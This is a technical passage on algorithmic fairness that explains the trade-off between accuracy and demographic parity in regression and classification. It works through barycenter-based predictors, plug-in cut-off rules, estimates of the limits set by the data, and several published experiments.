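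The general definition is the lowest average squared difference over all ways of pairing up the two groups. For single numbers, pairing by rank always gives this minimum. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) gives a small example in which one group has the values 1 and 4 and the other has 2 and 3. Pairing by rank gives two differences of 1, so the squares add up to 2. Pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 gives a total of 8.

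As in classification, we use the groups' barycenter, but it now minimizes the weighted total of squared distances and need not consist of definite decisions. At each rank, the weighted average is the number with the smallest weighted total of squared differences, so the barycenter's quantile function is Σ_a p_a Q_a(u), where p_a is again group a's share. Suppose two equal groups have normal distributions with means of 50 and 60 and a standard deviation of 2. Their barycenter is a single normal distribution with mean 55 and standard deviation 2, whereas pooling the groups produces two separate humps.

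Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that the best predictor under exact parity has the barycenter as its distribution. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet reached the same result independently in 2020, including for outcomes with several components. The predictor is

g*(x, a) = Σ_b p_b · Q_b(F_a(f*(x, a))),

where F_a(v) is the share of group a with a prediction of at most v. The employer first finds a person's rank within their own group. It then looks up the prediction at that rank in every group and takes the weighted average.

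To prove this, suppose the predictions have the same distribution ν in every group, as parity requires. Changing group a's predictions from ν_a to ν requires an average squared change of at least W₂²(ν_a, ν), the minimum over all pairings. The excess squared error is therefore at least Σ_a p_a W₂²(ν_a, ν). This sum is smallest when ν is the barycenter, and the rank rule attains that minimum. The argument requires continuous distributions because people with tied predictions have no definite rank.

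### The curve of Chzhen and Schreuder

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, derived the rest of the curve. They measure the disparity of a predictor f, which they call unfairness, by

U(f) = min over ν of Σ_a p_a W₂²(f_a, ν),

where f_a is the distribution of f's predictions in group a. U(f) is zero only under parity. With two groups, it equals p₀p₁ times the squared distance between them. By the result above, U(f*) is also the excess squared error of the parity predictor g*.

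They express the limit as a fraction α of the original disparity, so that U(f) ≤ α · U(f*). The best predictor under this limit is a blend of the two extremes,

f_α = √α · f* + (1 − √α) · g*,

and its excess squared error is

C(f_α) = (1 − √α)² · U(f*).

The blend moves each prediction a fraction 1 − √α of the way from f* to g*, so the squared changes are (1 − √α)² times those of moving all the way to g*. At every rank, the distance between a group and the barycenter shrinks to √α times its original value, so the disparity is α times the original.

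To see that no other predictor does better, treat the square roots of C and U as distances. Going from the original group distributions to those of f, and from there to the barycenter of f, covers a distance of at most √C(f) + √U(f). This route ends at a single distribution for all groups, and no single distribution is closer to the originals than √U(f*). Hence

√C(f) + √U(f) ≥ √U(f*),

and inserting the limit on U(f) gives C(f) ≥ (1 − √α)² · U(f*).

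Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed predicted salaries, with the same spread and means of 50 and 60 thousand. The squared distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations, so here it is 100, and U(f*) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Under exact parity, the employer adds 5 thousand to every prediction in the lower-paid group and subtracts 5 thousand from every prediction in the other.

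| α | Gap between the means | Change in each prediction | Disparity U | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

If the noise has a variance of 100, the root-mean-square error is 10 thousand with no limit on the gap, 10.3 thousand when the gap is halved, and 11.2 thousand under exact parity.

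The order of people within each group stays the same at every α. But people in different groups with equal predictions get different results, as they do with the lender's separate cut-offs. Under exact parity, a prediction of 55 becomes 60 in the lower-paid group and 50 in the higher-paid one.

Parity also reduces accuracy when the groups differ only in spread. If both groups had a mean of 55 but standard deviations of 8 and 12, the squared distance would be 16 and exact parity would add 4 to the mean squared error. The employer would have to spread out the first group's predictions and compress the second's until both had a standard deviation of 10.

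### Unequal groups and the choice of weights

Now suppose the higher-paid group makes up 80% of applicants. U(f*) falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, so parity adds less squared error on average. But predictions fall by only 2 in the majority and rise by 8 in the minority, where the excess squared error is 64.

Chzhen and colleagues point out that parity can make a matched pair of employees more expensive. At a rank where the majority employee earns 60 and the minority employee earns 50, both earn 58 under parity, so the pair costs 116 instead of 110. Total pay does not change because there are four majority employees for each minority employee, and the five cost 290 both before and after.

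Chzhen and Schreuder also allow weights other than the groups' shares. The table shows three choices of weights applied to this rank, with the excess squared error averaged over all applicants.

| Weights | Salary at this rank | Excess squared error | Pay for the five employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | 58 | 16 | 290 |
| Equal | 55 | 25 | 275 |
| Inverse to group shares | 52 | 52 | 260 |

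With group shares as weights, the minority's predictions move most of the way to the majority's. With inverse weights, the majority's predictions move most of the way to the minority's. Chzhen and Schreuder let the choice of weights depend on the application. Two published curves are comparable only if they use the same weights, since the weights affect both axes.

### How the axes shape the curve

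Chzhen and Schreuder highlight that halving the disparity requires only about 8.5% of the accuracy loss that exact parity requires. This figure is low partly because disparity is measured on a squared scale, so at α = 1/2 the salary gap has fallen by just 29%. Halving the gap itself requires α = 1/4 and 25% of the full accuracy loss. The fraction was the same for the group-aware lender in the loan example, but that result depended on evenly spread scores, and this one holds for continuous distributions of any shape.

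The curve becomes the straight line √C + √U = √U(f*) when both axes use square roots. Xu and Strohmer measure disparity by the average unsquared Wasserstein-2 distance between pairs of groups, and they describe the frontier as linear. A plot of total error also looks different because it includes the noise.

A developer can also reach the curve by minimizing the weighted sum C(f) + λ · U(f). Chzhen and Schreuder show that the solution is the blend with α = 1/(1 + λ)², so λ = 1 halves the gap. Every point on the curve corresponds to a finite λ except exact parity, which requires λ to grow without limit. The curve is convex, so the missing sections that Wei and Niethammer warn about do not occur here.

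The formula is this simple because C and U both average squared differences between predictions. They have the same unit, and the accuracy lost by reaching exact parity equals the disparity that the employer removes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and total variation distances are not related to C in this way. Doubling every predicted salary multiplies U by four but leaves both distances unchanged.

In the salary example, the two distances happen to be equal. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 thousand, halving the gap lowers both distances from 0.38 to 0.20. If it is 1 thousand, they fall only from almost 1 to 0.99. The excess squared error is 6.25 in both cases, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost from the reduction in either distance alone.

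Chzhen and Schreuder state that no comparable formula is available for these two measures, but they prove that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure of disparity is at most a constant times U to the power 1/4. This guarantee is weak because halving the bound requires cutting U to a sixteenth of its value. The constant is larger when one group is small or when many predictions lie close together.

The results so far are for group-aware predictors. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, studied group-blind ones and proved that under parity, the two groups' root-mean-square errors add up to at least the Wasserstein-2 distance between their actual outcomes. In one of Zhao's examples, the features carry no information about the group, and the outcome is a weighted sum of the features, with 1 subtracted in one group and added in the other. Every group-blind predictor then satisfies parity,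 so requiring parity doesn't reduce their accuracy. But the two root-mean-square errors of any such predictor add up to at least 2, while a group-aware predictor without a parity limit can make no errors. The accuracy lost to parity in this example therefore depends on whether one starts from a group-blind or a group-aware predictor.

### Estimating the predictors from data

In practice, the employer knows neither f* nor the groups' quantiles. Chzhen and colleagues, and later Chzhen and Schreuder, estimate them in steps:

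1. Fit an ordinary regression to cases with known outcomes.
2. Apply it to separate data from every group, which need not include outcomes, and add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties. Use half of each group's predictions to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate the value at each rank.
3. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction within their group, look up the value at that rank in every group, and take the weighted average.
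4. Blend the result with the original prediction, using the weights 1 − √α and √α.

The third step brings the predictions close to parity even if the regression is poor. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups' predictions is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of cases from the smaller group in the separate data. This bound is 0.06 for 10,000 cases but 0.6 for 100. Chzhen and Schreuder refined the method so that parity holds exactly on average over the random draw of the separate data, but a single fitted model can still deviate from parity.

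Meeting a disparity limit between the extremes is harder, because estimation error affects the disparity of the blend. Chzhen and Schreuder simulated a linear model with ten features, in which five groups differed only by a constant. For each setting, they ran 50 simulations with 500 observations each. When they used the desired α directly in the blend, the disparity exceeded the limit in almost half of the runs. A stricter blend that allowed for estimation error corrected this but had a consistently higher squared error.

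They also proved a lower bound for every possible method. Let δ_n be the excess squared error that no method can rule out with n observations, even without a parity limit. A method that reliably respects the limit α then cannot guarantee an excess squared error below

max{δ_n, (1 − √α)² · U(f*)}.

More data reduces the first term but not the second. In the linear model, with p features, K groups and noise variance σ², δ_n is on the order of σ²(p + K)/n. For ten features, two groups, a noise variance of 100 and 1,000 observations, that is about 1.2, up to a constant factor. Halving the gap in the salary example adds 6.25 to the error, so more data would not help much. For this model, Chzhen and Schreuder constructed a method that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

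### Ordinary regression as the main difficulty

Parity could also slow learning, since the developer has to estimate the rank-matching maps as well as the regression. The error bound in the original guarantee of Chzhen and colleagues never shrinks faster than 1/√n. In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Fukuchi (2025) obtained faster rates by using the smoothness of the maps from each group's predictions to the barycenter.

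Fukuchi measures error as the squared distance between an estimate and the ideal parity predictor g*, in the worst case over a class of problems. The lowest achievable error is at most a constant times the sum of two errors, one from ordinary regression and one from estimating the maps. It is also at least the ordinary regression error, because g* equals f* when all groups are identical, and a method that estimates g* well must then also solve the ordinary problem.

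For maps with smoothness γ (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the second error shrinks like n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. The error of ordinary regression on images, text or other high-dimensional data usually shrinks more slowly. When it does, it determines the overall rate, so Fukuchi concludes that developers can concentrate on improving the regression and adjust its output afterwards.

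The theorem assumes that the maps do not stretch or compress predictions by more than a fixed factor, and that the developer has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ. It guarantees parity only in the limit of large samples. The method replaces the simple quantile look-up with an optimization over families of maps, which Fukuchi acknowledges may be hard to compute. Although the theorem is about exact parity, its upper bound extends to the rest of the curve, because good estimates of f* and g* give a good estimate of any blend of the two.

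Xu and Strohmer object that adjusting the output requires each person's group membership until the last step, and that developers have to repeat the adjustment for every new model. They transform the training data instead, so that any model trained on it comes close to the best parity predictor. Their transformations are linear and match only the groups' averages and covariances. This makes them practical for outcomes with several components, which have no natural ranking. The transformations give the exact barycenter for normal distributions and an approximation otherwise.

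### The Communities and Crime experiment

Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, including Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 US communities. The task is to predict the number of violent crimes per 100,000 people, rescaled between 0 and 1. They divided the communities by the percentage of Black residents into a group of 970, with an average crime rate of 0.35, and a group of 1,024, with an average of 0.13. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

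| Regression | Squared error before | Squared error after | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance before | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Kernel | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Chzhen and colleagues emphasize that the relative loss of accuracy is smaller than the relative gain in fairness. For the random forest, squared error rises by 65% and the distance falls by 82%. But these percentages refer to different quantities, and the first depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. Squared error rises by a similar absolute amount for the random forest (0.013) and the kernel method (0.010), yet the relative increase for the kernel method is only 42%.

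According to the theory, U(f*) is at least a quarter of 0.22², or 0.012, because the group averages differ by 0.22 and the groups are almost equal in size. The measured increases of 0.008 to 0.013 are close to this bound. They need not match it exactly, because the fitted regressions are not f* and the remaining distances are not zero. Even a predictor with exact parity would have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of around 0.07 on average in a test sample of about 300 communities per group.

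Chzhen and Schreuder later traced full trade-off curves on the same dataset. They used 50% of the communities for training, 30% for estimating ranks and 20% for testing, and averaged over 100 splits. The blends based on a random forest did better at every level of disparity than those based on nearest neighbours or on the linear model with group constants. The linear model did reasonably well at moderate levels but could not reach very low disparity, because it shifts the group averages without changing the shapes of the distributions. They plotted disparity using absolute differences instead of squared ones, so halving it corresponds to α = 1/4 and, in theory, to a quarter of the increase in error at exact parity.

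## Estimating the curve from predicted probabilities

A developer can estimate the whole curve from a single trained model by treating its estimated scores as the true ones and applying the cut-off formula for yes-or-no decisions. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. The model doesn't need retraining for each point on the curve, because only the cut-offs change. How close the result comes to the data limit depends on how accurate the estimated scores are.

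### The plug-in procedure

Zeng and colleagues describe the core of the method in two stages. They fit scores for each group and then search over a single number to find the cut-offs. For two groups, with some checks added, the steps are:

1. Fit a model that estimates the probability of a good outcome, either separately for each group or with group membership as a feature.
2. Check calibration within each group, on data that the model was not trained on. Among people in a group with a score near 0.7, about 70% should have a good outcome. If they don't, fit a correction that maps raw scores to observed frequencies.
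3. Estimate the group shares p₁ and p₀, and call the group with the higher selection rate at a cut-off of 1/2 group 1. The threshold shift t then lies between 0 and the smaller group's share.
4. For a given t, compute the cut-offs 1/2 + t/(2p₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − t/(2p₀) for group 0.
5. Apply the cut-offs to fresh data, and measure the error and the difference of selection rates.
6. To meet a particular limit δ, search by bisection. Try the middle of the range for t. If the gap is still above δ, continue in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.
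7. Repeat this for several limits and plot the measured error against the measured disparity.

Bisection works because the gap never widens as t increases. It requires only selection rates, so a lender can run it on applicants whose outcomes are still unknown. The search should use separate data, since a gap tuned to equal δ on one sample will usually differ somewhat on another.

The slope of the curve is another check, because it should be close to −t. In the loan example, going from t = 0.08 to t = 0.10 raises the error by 0.45 percentage points and closes a gap of 5 points. The ratio is 0.09, halfway between the two values of t. If a plotted curve is much steeper or flatter than its values of t imply, the scores are probably wrong near the cut-offs.

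Step 5 measures the error using real outcomes. A developer could instead calculate it from the scores, counting the refusal of someone with a score of 0.3 as 0.3 errors. This calculated error requires no outcomes and is less noisy, but it is only correct if the scores are. It can also fall below the data limit, which the measured error can't do, apart from sampling noise, because it belongs to a rule that a lender could use.

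### Many groups and classes

With more groups and classes, there is no single t to search over. Xian and colleagues solve a linear program instead. Let γ_a(s, y) be the share of group a that has the score s and receives the decision y. As before, a score s lists the class probabilities s_y. The program chooses all the γ_a(s, y) to minimize

Σ_a p_a Σ_{s,y} (1 − s_y) · γ_a(s, y),

which is the calculated error. It has three sets of constraints:

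- For each score s, the γ_a(s, y) add up to the share of group a with that score.
- For each class y, they add up to the group's selection rate for that class, q_a(y).
- No two groups' rates for the same class differ by more than δ.

With 10,000 people and five classes, the program has about 50,000 unknown shares, which standard software can handle. Solving it again for each value of δ traces the curve.

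The solution assigns decisions only to scores that occur in the sample, but new applicants will have other scores. Xian and colleagues therefore solve one more small linear program per group to convert the assignments into a fixed bonus or penalty for each class. With continuous scores and K classes, the resulting rule differs from the original solution for at most about K² people per group, all on the boundary between two classes.

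They also prove that the disparity exceeds δ by at most the order of √(K/n_a), ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, where n_a is the number of people in the smallest group. For five classes, this bound is 0.1 with 500 people in that group and 0.01 with 50,000, up to a constant factor. A large total sample therefore doesn't make the bound small if one group is small.

Their experiments show the same pattern. They used logistic regression for the scores and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. On ACSIncome, a US census dataset of 1.6 million people, they compared men and women using two income classes, and five racial categories using five income brackets. They controlled the disparity almost exactly where data were plentiful, but a gap remained at δ = 0 in the tasks with more groups and classes. They suspect this was mainly because there was too little data for the minority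 groups. They did not recalibrate the scores, though they expect that doing so would have improved accuracy.

### How errors in the scores affect the curve

The search can equalize selection rates, and so achieve parity, even if the scores are nonsense, but poor scores reduce accuracy. Xian and colleagues show that the plug-in rule's error exceeds the data limit by at most the average distance between the estimated and true probability lists. For yes-or-no decisions, this distance is twice the average absolute error of the score.

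The bound often overstates the extra error. Suppose that in the loan example, every estimated score in group 0 is 0.05 too high and group 1's scores are correct. The average error of the scores is 0.025, so the bound allows 5 extra percentage points of error. The search reaches parity with cut-offs of 0.575 and 0.425 and approves 53.1% of each group. The true error of these decisions is 30.08%, compared with the best possible 30.00% with parity. The difference is small because the mistake only changes decisions about people near the cut-offs. The mistake also affects the other end of the curve, where everybody has a cut-off of 0.5. There, the gap is 18.75 points instead of 25 and the error is 28.91% instead of 28.75%, so parity appears to raise the error by 1.17 points instead of 1.25.

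Calibrated scores can still be far from the true probabilities. A model that ignores income may give everyone in a broad category a score of 0.6, which is calibrated if 60% of them repay, even if their individual chances vary widely with income. Xian and colleagues show that with calibrated scores, the plug-in rule is the best rule that uses only those scores. It may still be much worse than the best rule that uses the original features.

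Calibration is hardest to check in a small group. If 200 people are split evenly into ten score bands, an observed repayment rate near 50% in a band of 20 has a standard error of 11 points. A serious calibration fault in a small group can also barely change the overall error. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and its scores are all 0.05 or 0.95 when the true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. With a cut-off of 1/2, the group's error calculated from the scores is 5% and its measured error is 25%, but this puts the calculated overall error off by only one point. The calculated and measured errors are therefore worth comparing separately in each group.

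Tied scores can leave holes in the plotted curve. If a fifth of a group has a score of exactly 0.42, the group's selection rate jumps by 20 percentage points when the cut-off passes that value. The bisection then converges to a t where the gap is not close to δ. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, can create such ties even when the features are fine-grained, because it replaces the scores with a step function. Selecting at random among the tied applicants fills these holes. Xian and colleagues instead break the ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. For yes-or-no decisions and Laplace noise of scale 0.001, they show that this adds less than 0.2 points of error.

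### The best achievable rates

How quickly can any method approach the data limit as the sample grows? In their paper on minimax rates, Zeng and colleagues answer this for two groups. They first needed a suitable measure of success. A rule that breaks the disparity limit can have a lower error than the best permitted rule, so its plain excess error may be negative. They therefore add a charge for the violation:

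excess error + t · (D − δ),

where t is the steepness of the true curve at δ. This "fairness-aware excess risk" is never negative. If t = 0.1 and the disparity is 0.02 above the limit, the charge is 0.002.

They then consider the worst case over a class of distributions with three main parameters. The number of features is d, and β describes the smoothness of the score as a function of the features. The third parameter, γ, describes how few people are near the cut-offs. The share with scores within a small distance ε of them is at most a constant times ε^γ, so evenly spread scores have γ = 1 and a larger γ means fewer borderline cases. With n training cases, no method can guarantee a risk below a constant times

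n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The left term comes from estimating the scores and the right one from estimating the cut-offs. With ten features and β = 2, the exponents are:

| Borderline cases | Scores | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread (γ = 1) | −0.29 | −1 |
| Few (γ = 4) | −0.71 | −0.63 |

The term whose exponent is smaller in absolute value dominates. When scores are evenly spread, this is the score term, and ten times as much data only about halves the risk. The difficulty of the ordinary prediction problem then limits how fast the risk falls, as in Fukuchi's result for numerical predictions.

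When there are few borderline cases, the gap hardly changes as t moves, so a finite sample can't determine t precisely. Estimating the cut-offs becomes the harder task if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). If the most accurate rule already satisfies the limit, there is no t to estimate and the bound is the same as for ordinary classification.

Zeng and colleagues also constructed a method, FairBayes-DDP+, that attains these rates. It is a plug-in rule with two additions, a small offset in the cut-offs and a procedure that detects jumps caused by ties and randomizes there. They ran it 1,000 times on the Adult income data:

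| Disparity limit | Average measured disparity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 79.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 79.4% |
| 0.06 | 0.054 | 80.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 80.5% |
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 80.8% |

At every limit above zero, the average disparity was slightly below the limit. Plotting accuracy against the limits would therefore shift the curve sideways, so step 7 uses the measured disparities instead.

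### Estimating the data limit from soft labels

The measured error of a plug-in rule describes only one model, so Sharma and colleagues use the calculated error to estimate the best any model could do. They need only each person's group and soft label, which is a probability of the positive class instead of a yes-or-no outcome. They don't need the features or a trained classifier. If the soft labels are the true scores, they and the groups fully determine the group-aware data limit.

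They split the list at random into two parts. From the first part they estimate the group shares and the average soft label c̄, and they compute the cut-offs for a given t, moving any cut-off outside the range from 0 to 1 back to its nearest end. From the second part, with N₂ soft labels c_i, they estimate the error as

c̄ + (1/N₂) · Σ (1 − 2c_i), summed over everyone at or above their group's cut-off.

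This is the sample version of the formula for a lender who starts by refusing everybody and then approves applicants. The disparity estimate is the difference between the two groups' shares at or above their cut-offs. Without the data split, the same random fluctuations would affect both the cut-offs and the measurements.

Sharma and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values, and they give sample sizes sufficient for a chosen precision. To estimate the error to within ε with probability at least 1 − κ, (18/ε²) · ln(6/κ) soft labels in the second part are enough. For a precision of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 862,000. This worst-case guarantee is very cautious. In the loan example at t = 0, the usual normal approximation gives about 5,600 soft labels in each part.

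The first part has to be larger when t is large, because an error in a group's share then moves the cut-off further. It also has to be larger when many people have nearly the same score, because a small shift in the cut-off then changes many decisions. It has to be much larger when a group is small. To determine a cut-off to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, a size of about 3,500 is sufficient for a group that makes up half the population, at t = 0.1. The sufficient size is 5.6 million for a group that makes up 5%, at t = 0.04.

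These guarantees apply to a fixed value of t. Sharma and colleagues point out that they do not carry over directly to the curve produced by bisection, which chooses t using the estimated disparities. A grid of values fixed in advance avoids the problem but requires more calculations. Sharma and colleagues expect that a proof for all values of t at once is possible, since the rules form a simple one-parameter family.

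They tested the method on three sources of soft labels:

- In a simulation with Gaussian features, they calculated the true probabilities exactly.
- For CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people have labelled, they averaged the human labels of each image.
- For Adult, they trained a logistic regression on the ordinary yes-or-no outcomes and used its predictions.

They compared their curve with four other methods. Exp-Grad and Fairret train models under a fairness constraint or penalty, OxonFair adjusts a trained model's cut-offs on validation data, and MIFPO is also designed to compute the limit directly. Averaged over five runs, their curve had the lowest variance and lay below all the others except MIFPO, which was lower in almost all statistical parity comparisons.

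The simulation is the most convincing of the three tests because its soft labels are correct. On CIFAR-10H, each soft label is an average of a limited number of human labels, so it can take only certain values. This makes ties inevitable, but the theorems assume that scores between 0 and 1 are spread continuously. The average also measures disagreement between people, which may differ from the uncertainty that remains given the pixels.

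The Adult result is much weaker evidence. A logistic regression combines the features in a weighted sum, and real incomes may depend on them in other ways. The theorems require the true scores, and Sharma and colleagues leave noisy soft labels to future work. Their Adult curve is the data limit for an imagined population where the logistic regression's probabilities are correct. It lies below the trained models in their comparison, but this doesn't rule out a better model.

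### A bound from Blackwell's theorem

Wang and colleagues start from a table that gives the probability of each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, it has eight entries. Accuracy and disparity are both linear in the entries, so finding the most accurate table under a disparity limit is easy. But no classifier can produce most of these tables from the available features. For example, a classifier can produce the table with perfect accuracy only if the features determine the outcome. If the features carry no information about group or outcome, all rows of the table must be the same.

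Wang and colleagues describe the possible tables using a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when the second can be produced from the first by adding noise. A prediction is a processed version of the features, so it can't be more useful than the features in any decision problem.

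One can think of each decision problem as a betting game. A player chooses one of k bets, and bet i pays v_i(a, y) if the person belongs to group a and has the outcome y. A table is possible only if, in every such game, a player who knows the prediction wins no more on average than a player who knows the features:

Σ_ŷ max_i Σ_{a,y} v_i(a, y) · P(a, y, ŷ) ≤ E[ max_i Σ_{a,y} v_i(a, y) · P(a, y | X) ].

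Wang and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient, so a table that passes for all games belongs to some classifier.

Take a game in the loan example that pays 1 for correctly guessing whether an applicant repays. A player who knows the score and the group wins 71.25% of the time, so every table with a higher accuracy is impossible. This game puts no price on parity. For that, let the player either bet on an applicant or pass. For group 1 a bet pays 0.8 if the applicant repays and loses 1.2 otherwise, and for group 0 it pays 1.2 or loses 0.8. A player with the scores wins 0.2 on average. Inserting this into the condition gives

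error + 0.1 · D ≥ 0.30,

which is the tangent to the curve at exact parity. Each well-chosen game rules out everything below one straight line.

There are infinitely many games, so Wang and colleagues' algorithm adds them one at a time. It finds the most accurate table under the constraints so far, searches for the game whose constraint this table violates most, adds that game and repeats. Stopping early leaves out some constraints, so the result is an upper bound on the achievable accuracy. On their datasets, the bound was close to 100% before the algorithm added any games.

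The method works for several groups and classes, for several fairness constraints at once, and for group-blind classifiers. Wang and colleagues use the bound to measure the discrimination due to the data, which they call "aleatoric". They call a trained model's distance from the bound "epistemic" discrimination.

Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm for 20 rounds with six bets per game on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets. Two existing methods came very close to the bound, which suggests that the bound is tight and that new methods have little left to gain on these datasets. But they trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error, so the comparison doesn't show how well the methods work on new people. They also measured disparity by equalized odds, and the methods may be further from the limit under statistical parity.

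In another experiment, they randomly deleted 10% of the feature values in one group and 10%, 50% or 70% in the other, then filled the gaps with the most common value. As the difference in deletion rates grew, the bound and the trained models' curves both fell. No algorithm can recover the deleted information, so this loss counts as aleatoric.

The bound is valid only if the estimate of P(a, y | X), the joint probability of group and outcome, is accurate. An overconfident estimate makes the features look more useful than they are, which raises the right-hand side of the condition so that impossible tables can satisfy it. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, object that uncertainty in this estimate can make the bound vary widely.

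### MIFPO and representations

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) use fair representations to study the limit in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*. A representation replaces each person's data with a new, possibly randomized description Z, which others can use to train models. If the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z is at most δ, every yes-or-no rule based on Z has a selection-rate gap of at most δ. They aim to find the Z that allows the lowest error under this constraint, without training a complex representation model.

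Two theorems reduce the problem to a manageable size. The first allows the analyst to merge people in the same group who have the same score. By the second, each value of Z in an optimal representation comes from at most one score in each group. An optimal representation therefore pairs scores from one group with scores from the other. If equal numbers of people with a score of 0.7 in group 1 and a score of 0.5 in group 0 receive the same value of Z, their average score is 0.6, and the best decision is to approve them all, which gives an error of 40%.

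The resulting method, MIFPO (Model-Independent Fairness-Performance Optimization), fits calibrated scores for each group, sorts them into a histogram and then searches for the best pairing. At exact parity, the search is a linear program closely related to optimal transport. When some disparity is allowed, the search minimizes a concave function, which can have many local minima, and the solver that Kozdoba and colleagues use may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

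They computed curves for three standard datasets, Health, Crime and Law. The Law curve was flat, as one would expect from the groups' very similar score histograms. They also trained fair normalizing flows, a method that produces representations with a guaranteed limit on disparity. This method had higher errors than MIFPO and did not cover the full range of disparities.

MIFPO's curve lay below the estimate of Sharma and colleagues even though both used the same soft labels. They attribute this to MIFPO optimizing a different lower bound, through a substitute objective, with no guarantee of finding the true curve. This explanation is incomplete, because the two problems have the same exact solutions for two groups and yes-or-no errors. Any rule's decisions are a representation, and the total variation distance between the groups in that representation equals the rule's selection-rate gap.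 Conversely, any representation within the limit leads to a rule within the limit. In the loan example, pairing the applicants by rank gives an error of 30% at exact parity, the same as the cut-off formula.

The difference must therefore come from the calculation. MIFPO reports the lowest error it finds in a sample, which tends to be below the true minimum because the search fits chance patterns in the data. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error on separate data. The histogram can also lower the curve. If its points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a score of 0.03 is rounded to 0, which removes the 3% risk of error. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. A solver that stops at a local minimum produces a curve that is too high.

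### A bound from accuracy alone

Chai and colleagues try to estimate the model-class frontier, the best trade-off that any fairness method can achieve with a given network design. They were responding to earlier frontiers that real models had beaten, such as one that Kim and colleagues built in 2020 by randomly flipping a trained model's decisions. Random flips lose more accuracy than necessary because they reverse clear decisions as often as borderline ones. Chai and colleagues prove that under equalized odds, combining flips with cut-off changes is always more accurate than flipping alone if the model's trade-off between true and false positives has the usual concave shape.

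They compute their own frontier without a fairness method, by finding the true positive and true negative rates for each group that give the highest accuracy under a disparity limit. This is a small convex problem with two kinds of caps on accuracy. Overall accuracy can't exceed that of the same network trained without a fairness constraint. Accuracy within a group can't exceed that of the better of two networks, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone.

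This bound is easy to compute and does not depend on calibrated scores, but it can be very loose. In the loan example, the most accurate rule is right 71.25% of the time in each group. The caps also permit a rule with this accuracy that approves exactly half of each group, with true positive rates of 67.7% and 76.6% and false positive rates of 23.4% and 32.3%. The resulting frontier is therefore flat, as if parity required no loss of accuracy, when it actually lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. The caps only include those of Blackwell's games that reward correct guesses, overall or in one group, and leave out games that also penalize disparity. Chai and colleagues plot parity frontiers that fall noticeably at strict limits, but the caps don't guarantee that a frontier will show the full loss of accuracy.

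They also compared their own method with the post-processing method of Xian and colleagues, using trained models under statistical parity and averaging over three runs. Their own method retrains only the last layer of a network and gives each group its own intercept, so it includes group cut-offs as a special case. Each cell shows accuracy, then disparity.

| Dataset | No constraint | Post-processing | Last-layer retraining |
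|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6%, 22.9% | 64.0%, 1.1% | 64.2%, 1.3% |
| Adult | 85.2%, 17.7% | 83.3%, 3.2% | 83.6%, 3.0% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 82.7%, 18.6% | 81.3%, 3.1% | 81.2%, 2.9% |

The two methods differ by at most 0.4 points of accuracy, which is less than the spread between runs. Adjusting the output of an existing model did about as well here as retraining part of it.

### When a trained model beats the limit

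A measured point below an estimated data limit needs an explanation. The obvious one to check first is sampling noise, using a confidence band around the model's point. The two curves may also use different disparity measures or different information. For example, a model that uses group membership can easily fall below a limit estimated without it.

If the point still lies below the curve, the scores behind the limit probably contain too little information. This can happen even when the scores are calibrated. The lender who knows only each applicant's group gives everyone in one group a score of 0.6 and everyone in the other 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they lead to a "limit" of 50% error at exact parity, while a model that uses the scores in the loan example reaches 30%. On Adult, a more flexible model could beat the limit from logistic regression in the same way. The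 remedy is to get better scores, for instance from the model that beat the limit, and recompute the curve.

A limit that is too low is harder to notice, because no model will have an error below it. Overconfident scores produce such a limit, and a developer may then spend months looking for a better method that doesn't exist. The developer can check for this by applying the cut-offs used to calculate the limit to fresh cases with known outcomes. If the measured error is clearly above the calculated error, the scores are overconfident.

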